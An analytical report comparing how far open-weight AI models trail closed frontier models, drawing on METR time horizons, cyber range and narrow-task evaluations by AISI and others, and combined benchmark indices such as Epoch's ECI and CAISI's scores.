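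*How to game the METR plot* adds that developers could train their models to do well on the test. The paper that introduced HCAST, the source of most of METR's longer tasks, describes what each task is about, so a laboratory could collect similar problems in machine learning and cybersecurity and train on them. *How to game the METR plot* names Kimi and DeepSeek as models that could "shoot past" this way. It doesn't accuse anyone of doing so, and points out that developers have commercial reasons to train on such work anyway.

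Training towards METR's topics would distort the measured lag in favor of whichever side did more of it. If DeepSeek had done this and OpenAI had not, R1-0528's measured lag would be shorter than its lag on software work in general. But OpenAI has openly targeted the same skills for its Codex models, so the measured lag could equally be too long.

Barry's comparison of public and private tasks only partly addresses this. Similar results with and without the public tasks suggest that most models had not memorized published solutions. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and simple checks showed no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the research problems it did so well on. But the topics of the private tasks are also public, and training on those topics would raise scores on both kinds of task. Such training is hard to call cheating, because it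 would also make the model better at those topics. Someone worried about cyberattacks should care whether a model has been trained on them, whatever the developer's motive.

METR's larger task suite, TH1.1, partly addresses this. It has more long tasks and changed some horizons a lot, but the seven models for which METR lists both figures stayed in the same order. This is reassuring because release lags depend only on order, although most of the seven were far enough apart that a reversal would have been surprising. The published horizons for DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi still come from TH1, so the larger suite does not directly address the problem for them.

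The critic also questions whether horizons add much to plain accuracy, having derived a similar trend from each model's overall score alone, without looking at which tasks the model had solved. METR's data file lists every model's average score on the suite, which allows a simple check using the lags. Matching models by average score gives the same release lag as matching by horizon for five of the six DeepSeek and Qwen models. The exception is V3, which scores just below the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (47.4% against 47.7%), so its lag is 6.2 months by score instead of 3.5 by horizon.

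The fitted curve therefore matters very little for release lags, so objections to its shape matter little too. Nearly all the information comes from which tasks METR chose and how many of them each model completed.

### How testing conditions push the lag

Light elicitation makes an open-weight model look further behind than it is. METR spent only about a workday on each DeepSeek and Qwen model, and a better setup would presumably have raised their horizons. R1-0528 would overtake o1 if its horizon were 26% longer, and its release lag would then fall to 3.1 months. Changes that large do occur. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon was 53% longer in METR's old testing software than in its new software, though some of that difference may be chance.

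Token limits also make the lag look longer, though METR expected a larger budget to help only Qwen2.5-72B much. That model is so close to GPT-4 that even a small gain could shorten its lag by many months.

A scaffold that suits one model better than another can bias the measured lag in either direction. METR's main scaffolds are fairly generic. ReAct lets the model act, see the result and act again, while Triframe also has a language model give advice before each action. If these scaffolds held closed models back, the measured lag would be too short. METR (2026) tested this by running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, the scaffolds their developers built for them. Neither scaffold appeared to beat METR's default. This is some evidence that METR's setup holds closed models back little, but the test covered only two of them and doesn't show how much DeepSeek's models might gain from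 a scaffold built for them.

Weak elicitation may have lowered the measured horizons of older closed models more than DeepSeek's, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. METR tested the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an earlier scaffold than the one it used for DeepSeek. If a newer scaffold had lengthened Claude's horizon by only 8%, Claude would replace o1 as R1-0528's match and the lag would rise to 7.2 months.

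The two effects partly offset each other. The first is probably larger, given how much METR thought a different scaffold might help the DeepSeek and Qwen models. If so, the measured lags are somewhat too long, but finding out by how many months would require running the models again.

### A second attempt

Open-weight models are often much cheaper to run than closed ones, which has led to the argument that the gap hardly matters. A user can run the weaker model twice and keep the better result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then for n attempts:

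**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n**

On a task that takes a person 92 minutes, o3 has a 50% chance of success and R1-0528 has a 33% chance, according to its fitted curve. If R1-0528 gets two attempts and either success counts as a pass, its chance rises to 55%. On a 20-minute task, where o3 has an 80% chance, R1-0528 reaches 81% with two attempts. Scored this way, R1-0528's 50% horizon would be about two hours, and it would no longer lag behind o3.

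But the attempts are not independent. The 33% is an average over many tasks, some of which R1-0528 may always solve and others never. A second attempt helps only with the tasks in between. If attempts were independent, a second one would raise a 50% success rate to 75%. But near GPT-5's horizon, METR found that tasks split into thirds that the model always solved, never solved, and sometimes solved. With that split, and even odds on the last third, a second attempt raises the rate from 50% to only 58%.

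The same clustering appears across the suite. Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by model and task and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. About 60% would have been if runs were independent and each model's chance of success depended only on the task's length.

Suppose that, out of 100 tasks lasting 92 minutes, R1-0528 always solves 22, always fails 56 and has even odds on the other 22. It would solve 33 on the first attempt, as its curve predicts. A second attempt would add five or six, for a total of about 39, and further attempts could not take it past 44. This split is invented, but any split in which R1-0528 always fails many of the tasks gives a similar result, leaving it well short of o3's 50.

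The user must also recognize which attempt succeeded. METR's scoring program can do this, but in ordinary work there may be no such program. Choosing at random between two answers gives the same success rate as a single attempt. Retrying works best where success is obvious, as when a program passes a thorough set of tests. It works badly for a research plan or a subtle change to a large codebase, where checking the result may take as long as doing the work. Success is usually obvious when breaking into a computer system too, although a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

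The user of a closed model can also try twice. Under the same assumption of independent attempts, o3's horizon would rise from 92 minutes to about four hours, which is still twice R1-0528's two-attempt horizon. A lower price is an advantage for the open-weight model if the user has a fixed budget, but then the comparison should give each model as many attempts as the budget allows.

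## Time horizons and long attacks in cybersecurity

The newest open-weight model with a METR time horizon is Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Other evaluators have tested several newer open-weight models on long cybersecurity tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, estimated the models' time horizons on these tasks. AISI and Epoch AI instead looked for closed models with similar scores. The conversions between horizons and months below are this report's own calculations unless credited to a source.

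### Lyptus Research's horizons

In 2026 Lyptus applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity, which means finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. It tested models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts, who helped Lyptus estimate how long the tasks take people.

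The tasks came from seven benchmarks. A summary of the study, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, lists the range of human times in each:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| CyBashBench | Short terminal commands | 5 seconds to 5.6 minutes |
| NL2Bash | Turning plain-language requests into commands | 9.5 seconds to 18.3 minutes |
| InterCode-CTF | Security competition puzzles | 4.5 to 41.3 minutes |
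| NYU-CTF | Security competition puzzles | 35 minutes to 6.8 hours |
| CyBench | Professional competition puzzles | 37 minutes to 6.3 hours |
| CVEBench | Known flaws in real software | 2.4 to 4.6 hours |
| CyberGym | Memory faults in software | 2.8 to 6.5 hours |

Longer tasks also involve different kinds of work. Most of the shortest tasks are single commands, while every task of more than two hours involves a competition puzzle or a software flaw. If a model was good at commands but poor at finding flaws, its success rate would fall steeply as tasks got longer, even if length itself didn't make them harder for it.

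With a limit of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours and Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours. GPT-2's was about 30 seconds. Lyptus estimated that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, and the two newest models were above both trend lines. On METR's tasks, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, nearly four times as long, so a model's horizon on one set of tasks is a poor guide to its horizon on another.

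This is true even within cybersecurity. Lyptus's study grew out of one that Sean Peters shared in June 2025, in which the best models had a horizon of six minutes. Going from six minutes to three hours by February 2026 would have taken five doublings in about eight months, far faster than the trend in either study. Differences in method probably explain much of the jump. Peters acknowledged that he had given each model only one attempt at each task and had relied heavily on AI to estimate how long the tasks would take humans. All of his longer tasks came from hacking competitions. Peters and Jack Payne, who led the extension, planned for it to use repeated attempts, time estimates from a professional, and benchmarks with real vulnerabilities.

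### How far behind GLM-5 was

The open-weight model in Lyptus's comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5, which SemiAnalysis says came out on February 11, 2026. Lyptus put it 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. This is the lag of one model, though The Decoder reports it as the lag of open-source models in general. Neither The Decoder nor the summary gives GLM-5's horizon or the rule Lyptus used to calculate the lag.

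Lyptus seems more likely to have compared GLM-5 with the trend line than with a particular model. The 5.7-month lag is the same as the doubling time since 2024, which is what a comparison with the trend line would give if GLM-5 had half the frontier's horizon. Counting back 5.7 months from GLM-5's release gives about August 22, 2025. OpenAI had released GPT-5 on August 7, so a match with GPT-5 would have given a lag of 6.2 months, although a less prominent closed model could have been the match.

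On this reading, GLM-5's horizon was at most about 1.55 hours, which is half of GPT-5.3 Codex's. Half the trend line's value would be less, since GPT-5.3 Codex was above the line. GLM-5 would also have been more than 5.7 months behind the best closed models of the same month. But this reading rests on two numbers being equal, which could be a coincidence.

### Five times as many tokens

When Lyptus raised the token limit for GPT-5.3 Codex from two million to ten million, the model's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. An agent uses tokens to read the output of its commands, reason about it and try again after a mistake. Long tasks usually need more tokens, so a low limit mostly cuts off attempts at them, and those attempts count as failures. With a higher limit, some of them succeed, and the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

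The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed, which saved money but gave the model a second chance at each one. It might have succeeded at some of them on the second try even with the old limit. And if the ranges in the table cover all the tasks, none takes a person longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour figure depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

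Even so, the effect of unequal token budgets could easily be larger than the lag itself. The rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours is 1.76 doublings, or 10.0 months at Lyptus's recent doubling time. If GPT-5.3 Codex had ten million tokens and an open-weight model had two million, a trend lag of 5.7 months would appear to be 15.7 months. If only the open-weight model had the larger budget and gained as much from it, it would appear to be 4.3 months ahead.

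Giving both models the same token limit removes this distortion but may introduce a smaller one. AISI reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. A low limit may therefore hold back the newest closed models more than the open-weight models that follow them, making the lag look too short. The effect differs between task suites. On METR's tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first five million.

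The same number of tokens also costs different amounts on different models. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could buy almost twice as many tokens from GLM-5.2 and about 70 times as many from V4-Pro. A comparison at equal cost would therefore favor the open-weight models, if they could make use of the extra tokens.

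### Seventy narrow tasks and one long attack

AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on cybersecurity in July 2026. It used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, which are self-contained problems that each require a specific skill. AISI sorts them by the experience a person would need: 18 suit someone technical with little security background, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

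The second kind of test was a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent must carry out a whole attack. AISI's main example, "The Last Ones," imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens and averaged the number of steps completed.

AISI used a form of release lag, counting back to closed models that performed similarly:

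| Open-weight model | 70 narrow tasks | 32-step network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 4 months | Similar to Opus 4.5 (November 2025): just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Similar to Opus 4.5 (November 2025): 5 months | Below Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025): at least 7 months |

The last figure is a calculation, because AISI names no closed model that matched V4-Pro on the network. Sonnet 4.5 got further than V4-Pro and came out seven months earlier, so the lag is at least seven months. It is probably longer, since AISI did not consider Sonnet 4.5 to be at the cyber frontier. AISI summarizes its results for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro as a lag of four to seven months, which fits GLM-5.2 but looks too short for V4-Pro on the long attack.

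The result for narrow tasks is fairly robust. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 both on average and at each of the four levels of difficulty, including expert. When AISI ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task, both open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so the low token limit doesn't seem to have shortened the measured lag here.

AISI treats the evidence from the network as weaker, partly because it has only a few cyber ranges. It also can't tell why a model stops. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the technical skill for the next step or been unable to keep a long plan going. Only the second explanation would be evidence that open-weight models have particular trouble with long tasks. Because the steps come in sequence, a model that fails one can't show whether it could do the later ones, so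 a small difference in skill can lead to a large difference in steps completed. But AISI found broadly consistent results on its other ranges, which makes it less likely that a single awkward step explains the whole gap.

The security company Irregular also tested GLM-5.2, running it on its own machines. In Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model did better on bounded technical tasks than on multi-stage attack scenarios or open-ended research on real targets. This fits AISI's results but isn't evidence of a longer lag on long tasks, because closed models also tend to do worse as tasks get harder. The lag would be longer only if performance dropped more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

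AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did no elicitation specific to them. It also reports that the gap has narrowed since the open-weight models released between January and September 2025, which lagged by 6 to 10 months. That range comes from internal tests, and AISI has not published the models or how they were matched.

By the time Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the frontier had moved well beyond Opus 4.5 and 4.6. GPT-5.5 had completed all 32 steps of the network in three of ten attempts, and a newer version of Mythos Preview had done so in six of ten. GLM-5.2's lag of just under seven months does not reflect this progress. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, had not caught up either. On a benchmark of exploit development, CAISI found that K3 never achieved the most severe outcome in 41 attempts, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20.

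### Similar scores and a true time horizon

AISI's July comparison used average success rates for the narrow tasks and steps completed for the network, rather than time horizons. Getting a third of the way through a 20-hour attack does not mean GLM-5.2 has a time horizon of seven hours, or of any other length. AISI left its cyber ranges out of its time-horizon estimates because it had only two ranges when it published them.

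AISI has estimated true horizons for closed models from its narrow tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It reports the horizon at 80% success instead of 50%, again with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the frontier's horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

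The lag on narrow tasks is probably close to the lag that time horizons would give, since average scores and horizons gave the same lag for most of the DeepSeek and Qwen models in METR's data. The network result has no such link to a horizon. It is useful evidence about one long task, but it can't show how the lag changes from a one-hour task to a ten-hour one.

At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, the closed frontier's horizon would grow by 80% in four months. But Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the trend, and AISI could not measure how far. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. A trend lag behind either model would therefore have a very uncertain upper limit.

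### Later open-weight models

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August 2026, according to *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026). That October, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models on Epoch AI's cyber index, matching the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

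Epoch AI built the index in June 2026, using a modified version of the method behind its general index to combine about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit construction. The index does not measure how long tasks take humans, and a model can score higher on it without getting any better at attacks that take a day. The lag on the index is therefore closer in kind to AISI's result for narrow tasks than to its result for the network, although it is nearly as long as the network lag.

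Which closed models GLM-5.3 had matched depends on the date from which the six or seven months are counted. Counting back from its release in August gives January or February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex were among the strongest closed models. Counting back from October, when the estimate was published, gives March or April, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their large jumps in April. Counting from the release uses the release lag and agrees better with AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 in June.

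According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, Moonshot's open-weight model performed about as well as Anthropic's on three new cyber ranges with stronger security measures. Neither model completed the hardest range. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the lag is between four and a little over five months. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, describes Mythos 5 as a frontier model from six months ago, but that figure runs to the date AISI published the result, about a month after Kimi K3.1 Pro's release.

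The lag could also be longer than five months, because Mythos 5 may not have been the first closed model to reach this level. Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on several of them. If GPT-5.5, released on April 23, would have done as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro on the new ranges, the lag would be 6.4 months.

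Both models ran with the same agent software and tools, so differences in these did not distort the comparison. Refusals did not hold back either model, because AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and Kimi K3.1 Pro refused nothing. The first of the new ranges is a small corporate network with antivirus software on every machine and other recommended protections. Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded there in three of ten runs, at about $42 per success. With so few runs, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%, so two models with similar results could still have quite different true success rates.

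AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held since July. The December lag of four to five months on long attacks is shorter than GLM-5.2's lag of almost seven months on the earlier network, and about the same as GLM-5.2's lag on narrow tasks. This weakens the case that open-weight models are always further behind on long attacks than on narrow tasks, but not conclusively, because the ranges and the models were both different. A clearer test would compare Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on the new ranges with its lag on the narrow tasks.

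When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it announced that it had reduced the model's offensive cyber capabilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On Raschka's combined measure of general ability, the same model was only 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out. Some of the difference between two months and four or five may therefore reflect this reduction, which another developer with an equally capable model might not make.

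## Lags from questions and from combined scores

Time horizons and simulated attacks are expensive to measure, so most published lags come from question-answering benchmarks or from scores that combine many benchmarks. Either kind of score could stand in for time horizons if it gave the same lag for the same model. Epoch AI has scores for all eight open-weight models that METR measured, so this can be tested, although its question-answering scores cover only two.

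### The same models on different tests

GPQA Diamond is a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. MATH Level 5 is the hardest level of a collection of competition mathematics problems. In a comparison last updated in February 2025, Epoch AI ran both tests on dozens of models, asking each model to think step by step and put its answer on the last line.

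Taking every score from one evaluator avoids a large source of error. Anthropic reported that the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 65% of GPQA Diamond correctly, but Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs. Epoch attributed the ten-point difference, which is enough to move a model past several rivals, to evaluation settings.

The table compares the lags on these tests with the time-horizon lags. The last column uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines dozens of benchmarks. All the lags are calculated from METR's horizons and Epoch's scores. Each is a release lag, counted from the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. A dash means Epoch's comparison has no score for the model.

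| Open-weight model | Time horizon | GPQA Diamond | MATH Level 5 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 14.8 months | 7.0 months | 0.8 months | 14.8 months |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.2 months | – | 0.2 months | 3.0 months |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5 months | – | – | 3.5 months |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 months | – | – | 1.5 months |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.0 months | – | – | 6.3 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 5.7 months | – | – | 5.7 months |
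| gpt-oss-120b | 5.3 months | – | – | 8.0 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6.7 months | – | – | 6.7 months |

The ECI lags come from Epoch's October 2025 scores, except those for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, which come from the May 2026 version because neither model had a score in October.

The two Qwen models look much closer to the frontier on questions than on long tasks. Qwen2.5-72B answered 58% of MATH Level 5 questions correctly. The best score by a closed model in Epoch's table was ten points lower until OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, a week before Qwen2.5-72B came out. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 21%, yet Qwen2.5-72B had a slightly shorter time horizon on METR's tasks than the original GPT-4.

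The 18.2-month figure is fragile and could be as low as 6.5 months, but even 6.5 months is far longer than a week. METR had trouble running the model with a larger token budget, which may explain some of the difference, but METR expected no such problem with Qwen2-72B, which shows the same pattern.

Qwen2-72B's lags on questions are less certain than they look because Epoch's table is missing some versions of GPT-4. Qwen2-72B scored 38% on GPQA Diamond, and its match is the November 2023 version of GPT-4, which scored 43%. The table includes the June 2023 version, which scored 33%, but not the original from March. If the original had scored 38%, the lag would be 14.8 months, the same as on time horizons. The table also lacks the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Including it could raise the MATH lag from 0.8 to 1.9 months.

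Question benchmarks also give different lags from one another. Qwen2-72B's two lags differ by more than six months. In an earlier article, Epoch found that the best open-weight models trailed by 6 months on GPQA Diamond but by 20 months on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A single release can also change the gap. OpenAI's o1 scored 29 points higher on MATH Level 5 than Phi-4, then the best downloadable model in Epoch's comparison. Soon afterwards, DeepSeek-R1 came within two points of the leading model, o3-mini.

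### Where the combined score agrees

The ECI gives the same lag as time horizons for four of the eight models. The four DeepSeek models lag by an average of 4.3 months on both measures. Only Qwen2.5-72B's lag differs greatly between the two, and gpt-oss-120b was further behind on the combined score than on METR's tasks. These results don't support the idea that open-weight models generally look closer to the frontier on combined scores than on time horizons.

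Some of the agreement is luck. Qwen2-72B scored 125.47 on the ECI, just below the original GPT-4's 125.61. If it had scored slightly higher than GPT-4, its match would have been Claude 3 Opus, and its lag would have been 3.1 months instead of 14.8. Kimi K2 Thinking has the same lag on both measures only with METR's June 2025 estimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon. With the original estimate, Kimi's time-horizon lag is 8.4 months.

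The disagreements are also uncertain. DeepSeek-V3-0324's match on the ECI was o1-mini, which METR has not measured. In the May 2026 version of the index, V3-0324 scores slightly above o1-mini, so its match becomes o1 and its lag falls from 6.3 months to 3.6, although the model itself had not changed. Epoch's interval for gpt-oss-120b runs from 135.3 to 148.0, which includes the scores of both o1-preview and o3, models that OpenAI released seven months apart.

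The ECI also suggests that GPT-4's catch-up time of 21.5 months on time horizons is too long. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, scored well above GPT-4 on the October 2025 ECI, which gives a catch-up time of 16.3 months. METR had not measured that model.

A combined score already includes some agent tasks, so it is a weaker test of the difference between questions and long tasks than a pure question benchmark would be. For the DeepSeek models, the ECI was a good substitute for time horizons on average, but this doesn't show whether questions alone would have been a good substitute too.

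### FrontierMath and furniture

Harder questions can produce longer lags. FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI developed with funding from OpenAI, and many of its problems could take specialists hours or days. According to Our World in Data, its first three tiers contain 300 problems. A model gets one point for each correct final answer and nothing otherwise.

Voloskovets, reporting on Epoch's results for the news site AIgazine, put Chinese open-weight models about seven months behind the frontier on these three tiers. The comparison included closed models up to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Voloskovets doesn't explain how Epoch matched the models, so the figure can't go in the table above. The figure also excludes American open-weight models such as gpt-oss-120b.

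On the fourth and hardest tier, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the only Chinese open-weight model to solve any of the 48 problems, and it solved one. GPT-5 Pro solved six. These counts show that GPT-5 Pro was stronger, but they are too small to give a reliable estimate of the lag in months, since one more lucky answer would have doubled DeepSeek's score.

FrontierMath is not quite a question-answering benchmark as the term is used here, because models can run Python while they work. They can test a conjecture on small cases and learn from the output. A long lag on FrontierMath could therefore reflect difficulty with mathematics, with using tools, or with staying focused through a long task.

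Open-weight models also trailed by about seven months on a much less agent-like test. To measure visual and spatial reasoning, Epoch AI asked models questions about 60 photographs taken during the assembly of three pieces of IKEA furniture. The best scores rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. So a lag of more than half a year can appear even on a test without long tasks.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had also trailed American ones by an average of seven months on the ECI since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. This comparison is separate from the one between open-weight and closed models, since each country has both kinds. In mid-2024 the leading open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which made the open-weight lag shorter than the Chinese lag.

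### What the Epoch Capabilities Index contains

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and gives scores for 264 models. Some benchmarks are sets of questions, including GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5 and SimpleQA Verified. Others test agents on tasks, such as repairing real software in SWE-bench Verified. The list also includes FrontierMath, chess puzzles and the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI.

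No model has taken every test, so a plain average would favor models that took the easy ones. Epoch fits a statistical model to all the results and scores each AI model taking into account how others did on the same tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150 in both the October 2025 and May 2026 versions, so Epoch appears to set the scale by those two models. Between the two versions, R1-0528 rose from 139.6 to 142.2 and o1 from about 140.6 to 142.8, which left R1-0528's lag unchanged.

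In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of three months. It plotted the best closed and best open-weight scores over time, then measured how far apart in time the two lines were at each level of the index. In the detailed analysis, the average was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3.

Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against GPT-4's 126. Under the stricter rule in the table above, it had not matched GPT-4.

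Epoch AI changed its method for its May 2026 estimate. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag for each day was the time since that date, and the lags averaged four months.

To decide what counted as significantly better, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated every model's score each time. It considered an open-weight model to have plausibly caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. Both scores came from the same sample, so the comparison was paired, unlike any comparison based on METR's published intervals.

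The 5% threshold is generous because it treats an open-weight model as level even if it scores lower in 94% of the samples, when it has very probably not caught up. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag grew from four months to six. That two-month difference comes entirely from the matching rule, and it is larger than the change in the lag from three months in 2025 to four in 2026.

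The rule can change the lag for a single model, such as Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on April 20, 2026, and which scored 151.6. The first closed model with a higher score was Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released on November 18, 2025, and which scored 153.5. That makes the release lag 5.0 months. GPT-5.2, released on December 11, scored slightly higher, at 153.7. If Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.2 in 5% of the samples, then under Epoch's rule the count would start no earlier than December 11, and the lag would be at most 4.3 months.

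Epoch describes the 2026 lag as slightly larger than the earlier one. It may be, but the two estimates use different averages. The October method weights each level of the index equally, while the May method weights each day equally. A model that stays at the top of the open-weight ranking for months therefore counts for more in the May estimate, and its lag grows throughout that time. The earlier estimate's interval also reaches 5.3 months, which is easily consistent with no change.

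### How CAISI arrived at eight months

CAISI evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI's combined score covers five domains: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The domains are weighted equally, as are the benchmarks within each domain. Cybersecurity and software engineering consist of agent tasks, so agent tasks carry about 40% of the weight.

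CAISI used the simplest form of item response theory:

**success probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − δ)))**

Here θ is a model's ability and δ is the difficulty of a task. CAISI fitted both from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. Some are older tests that help place earlier models on the same scale. The formula has the same shape as METR's curve with one slope for all models, but it uses the fitted difficulty instead of human time. CAISI reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

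DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 1260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

To convert points into months, CAISI plotted the scores against release dates and fitted one straight line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The American line was roughly eight months ahead. V4 Pro also performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, and this match supports the estimate. CAISI compares countries, but the leading American models were closed and V4 Pro is open-weight, so the result also applies to the gap between closed and open-weight models.

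DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks in its technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. DeepSeek could choose which results to publish, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not have picked ones that made V4 Pro look bad. This is a good reason to trust CAISI's figure more, though even a set of benchmarks fixed in advance reflects someone's judgment about what to measure.

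CAISI's next assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), gave a shorter lag. It put the model level with GPT-5.2 overall, or 6.1 months behind. But the new score, based on 15 benchmarks, no longer included abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro had scored only 46% on ARC-AGI-2, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement from eight months to six could come from dropping that domain.

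### Questions and agent tasks within one model

CAISI's results for each benchmark allow a comparison that can't be made from a combined score. The table gives the scores, in percent, from its assessment of GLM-5.2. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are closed models.

| Benchmark | Kind of test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
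| FrontierScience | Science questions | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Mathematics questions | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics questions | 95.5 | 96.4 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics questions | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software agent tasks | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench | Software agent tasks | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
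| CTF Archive Diamond | Cyber agent tasks | 39.3 | 32 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| ExploitBench | Cyber agent tasks | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 |

On the five sets of questions, GLM-5.2 is never more than five points behind GPT-5.5, and it beats Opus 4.8 on three of them. On the agent tasks, it always scores below both closed models. It trails GPT-5.5 by 36 points on PortBench, where the agent rewrites command-line programs in another programming language, and by 31 on CTF Archive Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern.

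The mathematics scores are of little use for comparing the models, because every model scores close to 100%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, which is a bigger difference than any between the models in those three rows. FrontierScience is more informative because all the models have plenty of room to improve on it. GLM-5.2 is 4.5 points behind GPT-5.5 there, which is within the margin of error.

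SWE-Bench Verified fits the pattern less well. It consists of agent tasks, but GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 on it by less than six points. Something other than tool use must explain why its results differ from PortBench's. For example, PortBench is private, while SWE-Bench Verified has been public for years.

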